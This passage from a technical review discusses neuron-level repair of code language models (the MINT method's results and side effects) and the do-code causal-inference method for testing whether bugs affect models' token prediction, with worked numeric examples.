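| StarCoder2-3B | 81.0 → 93.5 | 92.2 → 98.3 | 61.9 → 86.1 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 77.3 → 88.5 | 82.5 → 87.7 | 58.0 → 80.9 |

The repairs removed between 30 and 78 per cent of the wrong tokens, depending on the model and task. Successful repairs needed only one neuron on average. Gu and colleagues measured these results on the same examples they had repaired, so the results don't show whether the models became better at programming.

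To measure side effects, the MINT paper uses 450 examples in which a repair replaces one token with another, such as `return` with `break`. A repair should change related examples in the same way and leave unrelated ones unchanged. Accuracy on related examples changed by 67.5 percentage points for CodeGen, 47.6 for StarCoder2 and 27.3 for CodeLlama. On unrelated examples, it changed by 15.6, 5.8 and 5.3 points, respectively. The paper's introduction describes MINT as free of side effects, which is hard to reconcile with the 15.6-point change for CodeGen. In another case, a series of repairs to a Bash command made StarCoder2 write `path_to` where it had correctly written `path/to`.

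A successful repair does not necessarily show that the edited neuron caused the error. Suppose the wrong token's score is 0.6 higher than the right token's, and a neuron with an activation of 2 contributes nothing to either score, so it played no part in the error. Changing the neuron's outgoing weights so that each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the right token's score raises that score by 0.8, and the right token then wins by 0.2.

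Gu and colleagues also distinguish neurons that cause a failure from neurons that can solve it, and MINT deliberately edits the latter. One of their experiments supports this distinction, because MINT still consistently fixed the failures when they gave neurons random scores in the first step. Those repairs hardly carried over to related examples, with a change of 0.1 points for StarCoder2 compared with 47.6 for the normal method, so the scores do help to find neurons with a broader influence. To test whether a neuron caused the error, a researcher would have to ablate it in the unrepaired model and check whether the error disappears.

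### Causal effects of changes to the input

*Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) presents do-code, a method that uses causal inference to estimate whether a property of the input code, such as containing a bug, affects how well a model predicts tokens. The method can also compare models with different numbers of layers. It doesn't intervene on neurons, so it can't show which of them produce an effect.

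Like the control pairs for neurons, the method is meant to rule out other differences between programs, such as length. Suppose a model's prediction error is 3 on long functions and 2 on short ones, whether or not they contain a bug. If 80 per cent of the buggy functions and 40 per cent of the fixed ones are long, the average errors are 2.8 and 2.4. The bugs appear to add 0.4, although they have no effect. Do-code removes such differences by comparing like with like. If $T$ is 1 for one version of the code and 0 for the other, $Y$ is the error and $z$ is a possible confounder such as length, the effect is

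$$\sum_z P(z)\left[\,E(Y \mid T=1, z) - E(Y \mid T=0, z)\,\right]$$

In this example, it is zero.

Palacio and colleagues compared buggy and fixed Java methods in a collection of 64,722. The distributions of prediction error for the two groups looked very different. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between them was 0.73 for a recurrent network and 0.67 for a small GPT-2 model. After adjustment for confounders, the estimated effects were −0.0003 and −0.0002. They concluded that the bugs themselves didn't appear to influence how well the models predicted code.

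The adjustment depends on choosing the right confounders. The estimated effect of removing comments changed too much under robustness checks to support a conclusion. Function length is also awkward to adjust for. The patched `save_name` is longer because it has a length check, so adjusting for function length could remove part of the check's effect. Researchers studying activation differences face the same choice when deciding whether to match vulnerable and safe functions by length.
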